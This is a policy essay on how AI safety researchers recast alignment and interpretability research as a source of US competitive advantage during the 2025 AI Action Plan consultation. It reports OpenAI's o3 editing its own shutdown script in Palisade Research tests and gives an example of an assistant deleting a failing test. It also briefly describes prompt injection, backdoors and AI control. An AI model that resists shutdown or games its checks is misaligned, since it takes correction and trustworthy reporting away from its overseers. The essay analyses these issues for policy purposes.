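# Selling AI safety research to governments as a national competitive advantage

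## The 2025 US consultation and why safety researchers changed their argument

In February 2025 the United States government asked the public what to include in its AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy for artificial intelligence. Several safety researchers, companies and think tanks replied with the competitiveness argument, which holds that the government should pay for AI safety research, the technical work of keeping AI systems reliable and under human control, because it would help the country lead in AI. In 2023 the usual argument had been about AI's dangers. When the British government founded its AI Safety Institute that year, its worries included chemical and biological weapons and humanity losing control of a superintelligent system (Meyer, 2025, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*).

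### What the government asked for

President Donald Trump started the process on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, with Executive Order 14179. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave his advisers on science, on AI and cryptocurrency, and on national security 180 days to write an action plan. The plan had to serve a policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in order to promote economic competitiveness, national security and "human flourishing". The order uses the word "safe" only once, in the title of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which Trump had already revoked. Trump also told officials to suspend, revise or rescind anything agencies had done under Biden's order that stood in the way of the new policy.

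The request for information (RFI), a notice that invites written comments before officials draw up a policy, appeared on 6 February, and comments closed on 15 March. In the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information* (2025), officials acting for the White House science office asked for the "highest priority policy actions" and encouraged concrete proposals. Each person or organisation could send one response of up to 15 pages. The officials suggested about twenty topics, from chips and energy to export controls. A few were close to safety research: "explainability and assurance of AI model outputs", security against attacks on AI models, and technical and safety standards. The notice does not contain the words "alignment" or "interpretability", the names of two main branches of the field. The officials also wanted to make sure that "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" would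 not hold back private companies. Proposals for new safety rules were therefore unlikely to be welcome, but a request for research money was consistent with the notice.

NITRD, the federal office that ran the consultation, counts 10,068 responses after removing duplicates and off-topic submissions. The IAPP's *AI in every home*, an analysis from an association of privacy professionals, puts the number from organisations and academics at about 755. More than 9,000 came from individuals, nearly all of whom wrote about copyright, so the total doesn't measure public interest in safety research. China was the common theme among the large organisations. Just Security, a law and policy journal, found concern about Chinese progress in nearly every submission it reviewed.

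### The field's own vocabulary

Safety researchers carve up their subject differently from the officials who wrote the notice. Five of their terms come up throughout the debate.

- *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test, so that a broken program appears to work, is misaligned.
- *Interpretability* is research that explains an AI system's behaviour, chiefly by examining its internal computations. A researcher might find a pattern of activity that precedes a chatbot's false answers, suppress it, and see whether the answers improve.
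- *AI control* covers techniques for keeping an AI system within set limits even if it is not fully trustworthy. A company might let an AI agent write software but have a weaker, better-understood model check every change before it runs. US government programmes use the term more loosely, for reliable obedience to human intent, which is closer to alignment.
- *Adversarial robustness* is a system's ability to keep working as intended when someone attacks or manipulates it. An email assistant has it if it ignores a hidden line in a message that instructs it to forward the whole inbox to a stranger.
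- The *alignment tax* is the extra cost or lost performance of an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. If a model scores three points lower in mathematics after its developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, those three points are the tax.

The notice mentioned explainability, which is close to interpretability, and security against model attacks, which is close to adversarial robustness. It mentioned nothing as close to alignment or control, so their advocates had to explain why the subject belonged in a plan for American dominance. That made the alignment tax awkward to discuss. If the tax is high, a government that believes it is in a race has a reason to postpone alignment. That reason disappears if alignment work makes a system more capable (a *negative* alignment tax).

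### DeepSeek, Paris and the retreat from "safety"

Two events in the weeks around the notice changed what officials wanted to hear. On the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Few people noticed at first, but by the following weekend DeepSeek's chatbot topped the free app download rankings, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says DeepSeek's AI should be 'wake-up call' for US industry* (2025). Fortune's *Trump calls DeepSeek a 'wake-up call' for U.S. tech* (2025) reported that US stocks then lost $1 trillion in value, including about $600 billion from the chip designer Nvidia. Trump told House Republicans that American industry had to focus on winning, though he also called a cheaper way of building AI "a positive". Days before, he had announced Stargate, a privately funded $500 billion programme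 of AI infrastructure. Meyer (2025) thought DeepSeek's low costs threatened the economics of an industry that American firms dominated.

R1's alignment training got much less attention. *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek's 2025 paper on the model, describes a late round of training meant to make it more helpful and less harmful while also refining its reasoning. This is ordinary alignment work, and it gives the competitiveness argument some support because a company building a cheap and successful model found it worth doing. But DeepSeek is Chinese, which is a problem for an argument about US advantage.

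The other event was the AI Action Summit in Paris, where Vice President J.D. Vance spoke on 11 February, five days after the RFI appeared. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he told the audience. He said countries would win it by building power plants and chip factories. He added that when a dominant company asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whether the rule would benefit the public or the company. He promised that the coming action plan would avoid an overly precautionary regime.

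Meyer reported that the United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Within days, British ministers had renamed their AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The US administration included its own AI Safety Institute in mass dismissals of recently hired federal staff. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) could not establish whether officials objected to the institute's work or just found new employees easiest to fire. In June, the Commerce Department turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lawfare describes a similar shift in focus from AI's risks to its benefits across the democracies in 2025, and attributes it to competition between states, pressure from industry and AI's growing record of success, as well as Trump's influence.

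Vance had mainly criticised regulation, which left room for advocates to ask for research money. Two weeks later, Judd Rosenblatt of AE Studio, a technology company that does alignment research, did so in *Alignment can be the “Military-Grade Engineering” of AI* (Rosenblatt, 2025). After a month of meetings in Washington, he reported that DeepSeek and Stargate had made policymakers take advanced AI seriously for the first time, but that some of them associated "safety" with compliance costs, delay and lost market share. He advised researchers to present alignment as a source of better products instead of a tax. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model towards the ones they prefer. He argued that researchers devised it to make models less harmful, and that the leading companies adopted it mainly because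 it made models more useful. He wanted the government to fund neglected alignment ideas in the way that DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, funds high-risk projects. He warned that if advocates kept describing alignment as a tax, the research might permanently lose political support.

Rosenblatt's is the most direct account of why safety researchers changed their argument, but he was an interested party. AE Studio stood to gain from the funding he proposed, and nobody else can check his impressions of private meetings. The underlying idea was also not new. He quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic, an AI company, reported that its alignment work had made large models more capable. In February 2025 he began to lead with that argument. Others without his stake in alignment grants made the same switch at about the same time. When the dismissals threatened the AI Safety Institute,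 Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Axios that losing its technical staff would undermine America's ability to lead in AI. A former Commerce Department official called the cuts self-defeating for an administration that wanted national dominance.

Some safety advocates chose the word "security" instead. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* accepts the new label provided that officials keep studying faults in the systems themselves as well as their misuse by criminals. It compares looking only at misuse to worrying about an aeroplane's pilot while ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe. The policy writer Anton Leicht doubted that relabelling would be enough. Leicht's *AI Safety Policy Can’t Go On Like This* argues that the early successes came from reaching politicians such as the British prime minister Rishi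 Sunak when they first encountered AI, and that this opportunity will not come again.

Washington was not entirely hostile to AI safety. The German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* points out that the administration kept some Biden-era policies on high-risk uses of AI, and that safety had drawn support from both parties. According to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, less than a year after the institute was renamed, officials had gone from dismissing safety concerns to something like mild panic, and the National Security Agency was using an AI model to hunt for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. The new alarm did not bring back the argument of 2023. Axios' *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026) found that the June 2026 policy centred on cybersecurity and national security, with broader safety concerns in the background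 and no mandatory requirements for developers.

### Three reasons to pay for the same research

A government might pay for safety research to prevent harm to the public, protect national security, or help the country compete. The aims in Trump's order match these reasons only roughly, since "human flourishing" is a much looser idea than preventing harm.

In practice politicians combine these arguments. The UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), a written statement by the technology secretary Peter Kyle, begins with prosperity and then turns to national security and crime. Kyle thought prosperity impossible unless Britain could reduce the risks of AI. Later in the statement, he cites an international scientific report on the possibility that AI models themselves will be dangerous, and not only the people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The American statement has less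 about harm in general. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), CAISI's duties include testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, looking for backdoors in adversaries' AI, assessing international competition, and securing American dominance of technical standards.

Suppose, for example, that a university team wants $3 million over three years to build a tool that detects backdoors in a language model by examining its internal computations. Backdoors are hidden behaviours that a secret phrase switches on. The team would use the same staff, code and experiments whoever funded the work, and would change only the first page of its application.

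If the aim is to prevent harm, that page might describe a hospital whose AI system passes every test and then recommends a wrong dose when a rare phrase turns up in a patient's notes. The team would promise to publish everything, since a hospital in Shanghai has the same problem. For a defence agency, the team would write about a foreign intelligence service that has planted a trigger in a model American contractors use. It would then have to negotiate what to publish, because a full paper would also show attackers which backdoors the tool misses. To appeal to competitiveness, the team would argue that banks and ministries hesitate to buy models they cannot inspect, so the first country with a working tool will sell more AI. It might add that developers who can see what their models compute will build better ones.

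All three applications could be honest, and one person can believe all of them. Rosenblatt presented alignment both as a short-term commercial gain and as a hedge against threats to human existence. But the reasons lead to different decisions once circumstances change. If a Chinese laboratory publishes an equally good tool in the second year, a funder concerned with harm gets part of what it wanted for free, while a funder paying for an American lead loses much of its reason to continue. If the tool works but makes every model 10% slower, a health ministry might accept that, as might a military agency for some systems. A funder paying for competitiveness would need evidence that buyers prefer a slower model they can inspect.

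Supporters and critics of the competitiveness argument therefore disagree about more than wording, and their dispute comes down to four questions:

1. Does safety research give a country an advantage, either through more capable AI or through AI that is easier to sell?
2. Did the argument win money that governments would not have spent anyway?
3. Does a funder who is paying for advantage end up with different research?
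4. Does the argument make it harder for rival states to cooperate on dangers they share?

The main test case is AI Forge, a university research programme on interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness that DARPA and the National Science Foundation launched in June 2026.

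## Interpretability and alignment as the key to leading in AI

Four interpretability researchers made the boldest version of the competitiveness argument to the White House in *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (Bau, McGrath and colleagues, 2025). They argued that dominance in AI will come from understanding how AI systems work, and that the United States was falling behind in the conditions needed to gain that understanding. The four were David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University; Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a computer scientist at MIT; Tom McGrath, co-founder of the interpretability startup Goodfire; and Sarah Schwettmann, co-founder of Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that audits AI models.

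A think tank, a policy fellow and the heads of two companies made related cases in the first half of 2025. Between them, these writers describe four ways in which safety research might help a country lead, and they often slide from one to another:

- *Knowledge:* people who can look inside AI models will discover useful things that the models have learned and humans have not.
- *Access:* an AI industry innovates faster if outsiders can study and modify its models.
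- *Adoption:* companies, governments and armed forces will choose the AI they can rely on.
- *Capability:* alignment techniques make models better at their tasks.

A government could accept one of these arguments and reject the rest, and its choice would affect what it funds. An official persuaded only by the argument about adoption would pay for tools that a bank or an air force could use to choose a supplier, while one persuaded only by the argument about knowledge would fund basic science.

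### New knowledge from inside the models

Developers can read every number inside an AI model, but they mostly can't tell what the numbers do. Bau and colleagues argue that this lack of understanding causes the unpredictable errors of existing systems and prevents anyone from building many ambitious applications. They compare interpretability to biochemistry, arguing that leading drug companies use their understanding of genes and chemistry instead of breeding new species blindly or guessing at medicines. On this view, AI developers still work like breeders, who train a model, see what it does, and train another.

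This is a fair description of how developers make models. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, agrees in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers grow AI systems more than they build them. But medicine is a poor guide to when understanding AI would give a country an advantage. Bayer sold aspirin for about seventy years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it relieves pain. Today's leading AI companies also got ahead by training larger models that they didn't understand. Biochemistry did eventually become central to medicine, and Bau and colleagues expect interpretability to need years more innovation than training AI. A government that believes it is in a race would want to know whether interpretability will mature before the race is decided.

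Their best evidence is cases where people learned from a machine. Researchers extracted concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. One later became world champion, though nothing in the comment links that win to the lessons. Scientists also found tens of thousands of "features", internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in the biology model Evo 2, and were still analysing them for insights into genomics. McGrath's company, Goodfire, has continued this kind of work. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution, he and a colleague discuss results on predicting Alzheimer's disease.

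This can make a country the leader only if interpretability tools extract the knowledge in a form that people can use. Bau and colleagues are very confident that they will, writing that with the right tools "no cognitive mystery is beyond reach". Two months earlier, Bau and McGrath had co-written, with 27 others, a much longer survey of what the field could not yet do, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but he thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the company had found about 3% of them at most.

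The country that pays for the work also has to benefit before its rivals do. The chess example isn't encouraging. AlphaZero came from DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and no American has been world champion since Bobby Fischer in the 1970s. Once researchers had published the new concepts, any player could study them. The advantage might last longer in medicine, because a company that used interpretability to find a drug could patent it, but the first company to do so could be in any country.

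### Opening closed models without giving them away

Bau and colleagues also compare OpenAI and other American developers to AOL, the company that controlled internet access for millions of Americans around 2000. AOL thought controlling access would be enough. Google, Amazon and Meta overtook it by organising what was on the web and making it understandable, or "interpretable", as the researchers put it. They expect AI companies that keep their models closed to be overtaken as AOL was.

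The history supports part of this. On the open web, people could publish and build businesses without asking AOL, and the open web won. But AOL also lost dial-up customers to broadband, which had nothing to do with interpretability. Google made other people's web pages easier to find and use without ever explaining its own software, and it still guards the details of how it ranks search results. A closed chatbot is arguably more like Google than AOL, since it organises human knowledge for people who don't know how it works.

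To study a model's internal computations, researchers need its parameters (the numbers learned in training) or some other way to observe those computations. OpenAI offered neither for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek published the parameters of R1. Bau and colleagues report that interpretability research on reasoning models therefore concentrated on R1, even though they considered OpenAI's models superior. In their view, this put Chinese AI in the lead in the latest interpretability work.

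That conclusion confuses the model being studied with the people studying it. An American laboratory that studies R1 is still American, and DeepSeek can learn no more from the laboratory's papers than anyone else can. The comment also contains no count of studies. A better reason for concern is that findings about R1 might not hold for the American models that hospitals and government agencies buy. Startups have a related problem, because they can't safely build a product on access that a developer might withdraw.

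Bau directs a project that is meant to solve this, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). When a language model reads a sentence, it passes the words through many layers of calculation, and each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. An ordinary chatbot service hides these and returns only text. NDIF would let researchers see and change the activations without handing over the parameters:

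1. A company runs its model on secure servers and keeps control of the parameters.
2. A researcher writes a short program. It might record the activations in one layer as the model reads a question, suppress one pattern, and let the model finish its answer.
3. The program travels to the servers and runs next to the model.
4. The researcher gets the results, while the company monitors what people do and limits how much data they can download.

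The download limit would work because a model is far larger than the measurements researchers take from it. A model with 400 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 800 gigabytes, while the activations for one word in one layer might be 16,000 numbers, or 32 kilobytes. A researcher allowed 32 megabytes a day could take a thousand such measurements daily, but would need about 68 years to download the whole model. Bau and colleagues write both that NDIF "precludes copying" and that it minimises the risk. The second claim is safer, because a rival could still use the model's answers and activations to train an imitation.

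They asked the government for sustained funding, from DARPA and the National Science Foundation among others, for interpretability research and infrastructure such as NDIF. They also asked for a working group on interpretability and control standards at NIST, the US standards agency, and for computing power reserved for interpretability research. AI Forge later overlapped with some of these requests. The comment doesn't specify an amount of funding, and none of its requests would require a company to put its model on NDIF. Without a company's consent, researchers could use NDIF only on models whose parameters they can already get.

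Other respondents also thought that openness would help the country compete. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, called open innovation a strategic advantage and asked the government to protect access to open models. For openness to help, outsiders would have to contribute more than the leading companies lose by sharing, and much of the benefit would have to stay in the country. Bau and colleagues predicted that China's open ecosystem would beat America's closed one if nothing changed. A year later it had not, at least in model performance. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported in April 2026 that DeepSeek put its own new model, V4, three to six months behind the leaders.

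Goodfire and Transluce, two of the signatories' organisations, have since gained access to a closed company by another route. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names them among four outside groups that will assess its models and safeguards. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on site checking how well the company's own tests capture deception and similar behaviour. The access appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). It also depends on a private agreement with one company, whereas Bau and colleagues had wanted a common standard that startups and universities could use too.

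### Reliability as a selling point

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put more weight on customers in its own reply to the White House. It argued that American firms are more likely to become "the provider of choice for the world" if their models are more reliable than foreign ones. Governments and large organisations take a long time to choose a supplier, so the first reliable product might keep its place for years. IFP added that unreliability was delaying military use of AI.

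IFP proposed a "grand challenge" for interpretability, comparable in ambition to the Human Genome Project. Defence and intelligence agencies would describe the kinds of interpretability they want, and the government would offer prizes for different parts of the problem or promise to buy any solution that met set criteria. The advantage over ordinary grants is that the government pays only for success, but officials would first have to define success. Geneticists knew roughly how long the human genome was and could measure how much of it they had read, whereas interpretability researchers have not agreed on what a complete explanation of a model would look like. IFP itself recommends prizes for fields in which someone can specify a clear goal. The genome project is also an odd model for gaining a national lead, since scientists from several countries carried it out and gave the results away.

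The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a June 2025 memo, contains the most detailed version of the adoption argument. Its likely author is Matteo Pistillo, whom the Federation's *AI Safety Policy Entrepreneurship Fellowship* lists as a fellow and as a governance researcher at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models. The fellowship dealt only with AI safety that year, but the memo's title is about technological leadership, so the memo is a good example of the shift from a safety argument to a leadership argument.

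The memo begins with a 2021 warning from a national commission on AI that if AI systems are unpredictable, leaders won't adopt them, operators won't use them and Congress won't fund them. It then notes that AI companies thought they might need 5 to 10 years to understand their models reliably, while some outside experts expected AI with general human-level abilities as early as 2027. If both forecasts were right, the government would have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind. To avoid that choice, the memo recommends making interpretability a priority in the national research plan, signing research agreements with AI companies and interpretability groups, and favouring interpretable systems in federal purchasing.

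The memo also describes problems that better tools might fix. Developers can already edit a fact inside a model or remove dangerous information from it, but either operation can damage the model's other abilities. If they knew how the model stored the information, they might be able to remove it with less damage. They might also learn why carefully worded prompts, known as jailbreaks, get past a model's safety training, instead of discovering each one by trial and error. These advances would make models more reliable, but when the memo was written they were still possibilities.

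The purchasing proposal would create demand for interpretability most directly, but it is also the hardest to carry out. Officials would need a way to rank models by how well people understand them, which the memo concedes is difficult to define. The memo also acknowledges sceptical work such as AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, which questions whether more than a decade of this research will translate into practice.

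Amodei gives the clearest example of lost sales, which is mortgage lending. The law requires lenders to be able to explain their decisions, so they can't use a model whose reasoning nobody can trace. He also told competitors that Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in industries that value explanations, and that any competitors who didn't like the idea should invest in interpretability themselves.

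This threat complicates the request for government funding, because if customers will pay more for a model they can understand, AI companies already have a reason to fund the research. IFP answers that private firms concentrate on commercial applications and neglect reliability, and the federation's memo makes a similar point about research without immediate returns. The case for public money therefore depends on interpretability being valuable enough to win markets but too slow to pay off, or too easy for others to copy, for companies to fund it adequately. Slowness is a good reason for a government to step in, but ease of copying is an awkward one, because research that benefits rival companies will probably benefit rival countries too.

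Buyers would also have to notice the difference. A hospital can't easily tell whether a model makes fewer errors because its developer understands it or because the developer tested it more. If more testing and training produce the same reliability at a lower cost, the adoption argument supports reliability research in general rather than interpretability in particular.

### Alignment as better engineering

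Rosenblatt of AE Studio relied more on capability, and his favourite comparison was with the F-16 fighter jet. In his telling, a group of reformers known as the Fighter Mafia wanted a light, agile aircraft when American commanders preferred heavy, well-armed ones. Military leaders thought the idea naive, but the resulting F-16 outperformed heavier fighters. Air forces around the world bought it because it was good, whatever they thought of the reformers' theories. Rosenblatt expects aligned AI to win customers in the same way.

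No physical law connects alignment to performance the way one connects a fighter's light weight to its agility, so researchers have to check each technique. Rosenblatt accepts that the drawbacks of some techniques will outweigh their benefits. He supports his claim with ten technical papers. The F-16's history is also more complicated than he suggests. Before production, the US Air Force made the aircraft heavier and gave it a ground-attack role, over the reformers' objections, so foreign buyers got a compromise design.

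His proposals go beyond grants. The government could give computing credits or preference in contracts to firms that adopt the best alignment methods. It could fund AI agents to do alignment research, which he thought worthwhile even if only about 1% of their output proved useful. Data centres on federal land could reserve part of their computing power for "capability-friendly" alignment research. That condition might exclude a method for shutting down a dangerous model, however valuable, if it did nothing for the model's performance.

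Rosenblatt (2025) made this argument in *AI Is Learning to Escape Human Control*, published in the Wall Street Journal on 1 June. In tests by the non-profit Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model edited a script that would have shut it down in 79 of 100 trials, and it still did so 7% of the time when the researchers told it to allow the shutdown. Rosenblatt writes that the model "rewrote its own code", but this overstates his own description, in which o3 changed the shutdown script and not itself. He then argues that the research needed to prevent such behaviour also makes AI valuable. His example is again reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he credits with turning an existing OpenAI model into ChatGPT and adding trillions of dollars to the value of AI. He concludes that whoever finds the next such breakthrough will "dominate the entire AI economy".

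Even if he is right about the money, his example doesn't support that conclusion. The technique greatly increased the value of AI, but researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published it in 2017, and companies in several countries now use it. DeepSeek's alignment training for R1 belongs to the same family of methods.

The article misstates the purpose of a fund that it cites as evidence of a Chinese challenge. According to Rosenblatt, China announced in January 2025 that it had set up an $8.2 billion fund "dedicated to centralized AI control research". He has the amount and the month right, but Global Times' *China sets up 60 billion yuan investment fund to accelerate AI innovations* (2025) describes a private equity partnership, which buys stakes in companies. An official who oversees the fund said in April that it would invest in computing power, algorithms, data and applications, and singled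 out robots and other AI that acts in the physical world, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). Ma and Tan's *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (2025) reports that another official spoke of AI infrastructure and cutting-edge technologies.

The fund has an investment horizon of 13 years and got almost all of its money from China's state fund for the chip industry, according to zhangxinyue (2025) of the Chinese business site TMTPost. It invests in AI companies. *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (Fan and Li, 2026) lists it among the backers of DeepSeek's first financing round, which raised $7 billion and closed in June 2026. None of these reports mentions research on keeping AI under control. Rosenblatt may have misread the word "controllable", which Chinese officials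 often use for technology that doesn't depend on foreign suppliers. Some of the companies in the fund's portfolio may do alignment work, as DeepSeek does, but that is very different from spending $8.2 billion on alignment. The article gave no other figure for Chinese spending, so American readers came away with a greatly inflated idea of what their country had to match.

Another problem with the capability argument is that a company paying for interpretability to improve performance will be tempted to train its models directly on what the tools measure. Amodei advises against this in commercial models because a model may learn to produce good readings even when it has problems. He wants developers to use interpretability as an independent check, much as a teacher uses an exam that the students haven't seen.

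### A lead as a way to buy time

Most of these writers argue that safety research will help America stay ahead. Amodei also argues the reverse, that staying ahead would give safety research time to succeed. He thought that AI amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. He wanted something like a medical scan for AI models, which could reveal a tendency to deceive or seek power. He was willing to bet that researchers would have one within 5 to 10 years, so the AI he described could arrive before the scan is ready.

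His solution involves export controls, the rules that stop American companies from selling advanced AI chips to China. He argues that well-enforced controls could give democracies a lead of one or two years, part of which they could spend on interpretability before building the most powerful systems. If the United States and China reached those systems at the same time, neither would dare to slow down.

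The lead may be too short by his own figures. He was writing in 2025, so 5 to 10 years means 2030 to 2035, at least three years after his later date for powerful AI. Even a two-year pause wouldn't close that gap. The plan looks better under Anthropic's more ambitious internal goal, which was to use interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

American companies would also have to agree to wait, and in a footnote Amodei doubts that they would, comparing slowing the market to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might make a pause just barely possible, and that such evidence would most likely come from interpretability. But then interpretability would have to make a good deal of progress before a pause gave researchers the extra time.

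Amodei asks governments for chip controls and for light rules requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models. He provides much of the reasoning for the competitiveness argument but, unlike most people who make it, doesn't ask for research grants, so an official could support everything in his essay without giving a university any money.

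### Who would receive the money

Several of these writers lead organisations that could benefit from what they propose. Bau directs NDIF, which his group's first request lists as a candidate for funding. The same request covers grants to private companies, and McGrath is chief scientist of one, Goodfire. Schwettmann's Transluce does paid work for AI laboratories and governments, and Hadfield-Menell runs an academic group that could apply for research grants. Bau and colleagues disclose these positions at the start of their comment. Rosenblatt's AE Studio has a similar stake in alignment grants. If Pistillo wrote the federation's memo, his employer stood to gain from its call for robust AI evaluations. Amodei has a commercial interest, because chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and the company was investing in interpretability startups when he urged everyone to take interpretability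 more seriously. IFP is the exception, since it runs no laboratory that could win the prizes it proposes.

This is normal in science policy, where the people who understand a subject best usually want more money for it. It matters more here because the writers also cite, advise and write with one another. The Federation of American Scientists memo cites Bau and colleagues and IFP for its claim that interpretability could secure American leadership. It also quotes Amodei on the urgency of the work, and he thanks McGrath for comments on his essay. The memo thanks Lee Sharkey and Lucius Bushnaq, among others, for advice, and both of them wrote the survey of open problems with Bau and McGrath.

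## Companies and think tanks that asked for testing and security

Several of the most prominent companies and safety-minded think tanks asked the White House to test AI models for dangerous abilities, stop foreign spies from stealing the models, and keep advanced chips out of China. They didn't ask for the research that Bau and colleagues wanted. Anthropic's omission is the most surprising, because its chief executive, Amodei, published his essay on the urgency of interpretability only weeks later.

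### Anthropic's ten pages

Anthropic (2025) sent its response on 6 March. The company used "powerful AI" to mean systems that match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work alone for days or weeks, and it shared Amodei's forecast of when they might arrive.

Anthropic's first request was that the administration keep the AI Safety Institute and have NIST, the institute's parent agency, develop national security evaluations with the intelligence and defence agencies. Such an evaluation might measure whether a model helps a novice make a biological weapon more than a textbook or a search engine would. A company can run much of the test itself, but judging whether the model's advice would work takes specialist and sometimes secret knowledge. Anthropic reported that its Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become better at some aspects of weapons development. It also reported that DeepSeek's R1 answered most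 questions about biological weapons, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear.

Anthropic thought officials first needed the means to gather evidence of critical risks to national security, and that the government should then make tests compulsory if there was such evidence.

Anthropic wanted export controls to cover the H20, a chip that Nvidia could still sell to China and that is good at running trained models. It also wanted countries with a high risk of smuggling to sign an agreement with the US government before hosting data centres with more than 50,000 American chips. Buyers in many countries could order up to 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $40 million, without a review, and Anthropic wanted to lower that limit.

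Anthropic's requests on laboratory security follow from those on chips. Training a model takes a huge amount of computing, but the resulting parameters, or weights, fit on a few hard drives. A rival that steals them gets the benefit of chips it was not allowed to buy. Anthropic therefore asked the government to have intelligence agencies share warnings with AI companies, speed up security clearances for the companies' staff, and create new NIST standards for protecting the computers that train and run models. It also asked for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors.

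Anthropic does not ask for money for alignment or interpretability research anywhere in the ten pages. The closest request, the last of eight on laboratory security, is for a government study of what might be needed for "sufficient control over and security of highly agentic models", meaning models that act with little supervision. The study would examine security requirements, not develop control techniques. The word "interpretable" appears only where the company describes the systems it is trying to build.

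When the administration published its plan in July, Anthropic praised it for prioritizing interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness, which the company called lines of research "that must be supported". Many of the plan's recommendations reflected Anthropic's own response, as the company noted, but the one to prioritize this research did not.

### Counting the requests

Two groups have tried to analyse all the responses. IFP's *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) comes closest to counting the requests. IFP, which had itself proposed a prize programme for interpretability, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from the 721 submissions it attributed to organisations, then labelled each with one or more topics.

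- Infrastructure: 1,129
- Security: 721 (the match with the number of organisations appears to be a coincidence)
- Evidence of AI's risks: 605
- Basic science: 462
- Export controls: 194

IFP mentions funding for interpretability as a theme under evidence of risks, and defence funding for robustness and explainability as a theme under basic science. It gives no number for either theme, or for alignment. The number for basic science is a poor substitute because that topic also includes computing power for biologists and climate scientists.

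Think tanks tended to concentrate on security and export controls. The leading AI developers tended to avoid the topic of evidence of risks, under which IFP placed interpretability. Universities tended to concentrate on basic science and infrastructure. Stanford HAI, for example, asked for sustained federal research funding, gave robustness and interpretability as examples of what such funding supports, and cited Chinese state spending as a reason.

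In *The People Have Spoken*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) classified responses by outlook instead of counting requests. They used a language model to assign each response up to two of six "worldviews", such as accelerationist or safety advocate, and read 45 responses closely themselves. They concluded that industry largely did not advocate for safety, with Anthropic a notable exception. But their evidence for the exception is Anthropic's requests for testing, laboratory security and the survival of the AI Safety Institute.

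Carvão and colleagues' method is also badly suited to finding the competitiveness argument. They told the language model to label a response "National Security Hawk" if it emphasised American leadership in international competition. A researcher who asked for alignment grants so that America could beat China would therefore be labelled a hawk, possibly with "safety advocate" as a second label. The two language models they compared agreed on worldviews only about 85% of the time.

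So nobody has published a count of how many organisations asked for alignment or interpretability research.

### Five other responses

The five responses compared here were chosen because they come from organisations that build advanced AI or work on its risks. Other organisations may have asked for more research. OpenAI (2025) and Google both replied on 13 March, Google with its 12-page *Response to the National Science Foundation's and Office of Science & Technology* (2025). The *FMF Response* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a non-profit research group. The fifth is from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), the advocacy group that Brad Carson leads.

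| Respondent | Main requests | Reason given | Alignment or interpretability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Voluntary testing in return for protection from state AI laws; easier exports to friendly countries; freedom to train on copyrighted work; infrastructure | China wants to lead by 2030, and state laws slow American companies | No |
| Google | Energy; "balanced" export controls; federal law that overrides state laws; foundational research; work with national laboratories on cyber and weapons risks | America's lead is not assured, and bad regulation could lose it | Not among its research priorities |
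| Frontier Model Forum | Better measurement of AI's abilities and risks; government testing; cooperation with foreign institutes | The government knows things about weapons that companies don't | Neither by name |
| IAPS | Security standards for model weights; controls on the H20; tests for dangerous abilities; research on security and reliability | Customers must trust American AI, and the government should prepare early | Explainability by name; some interpretability in substance |
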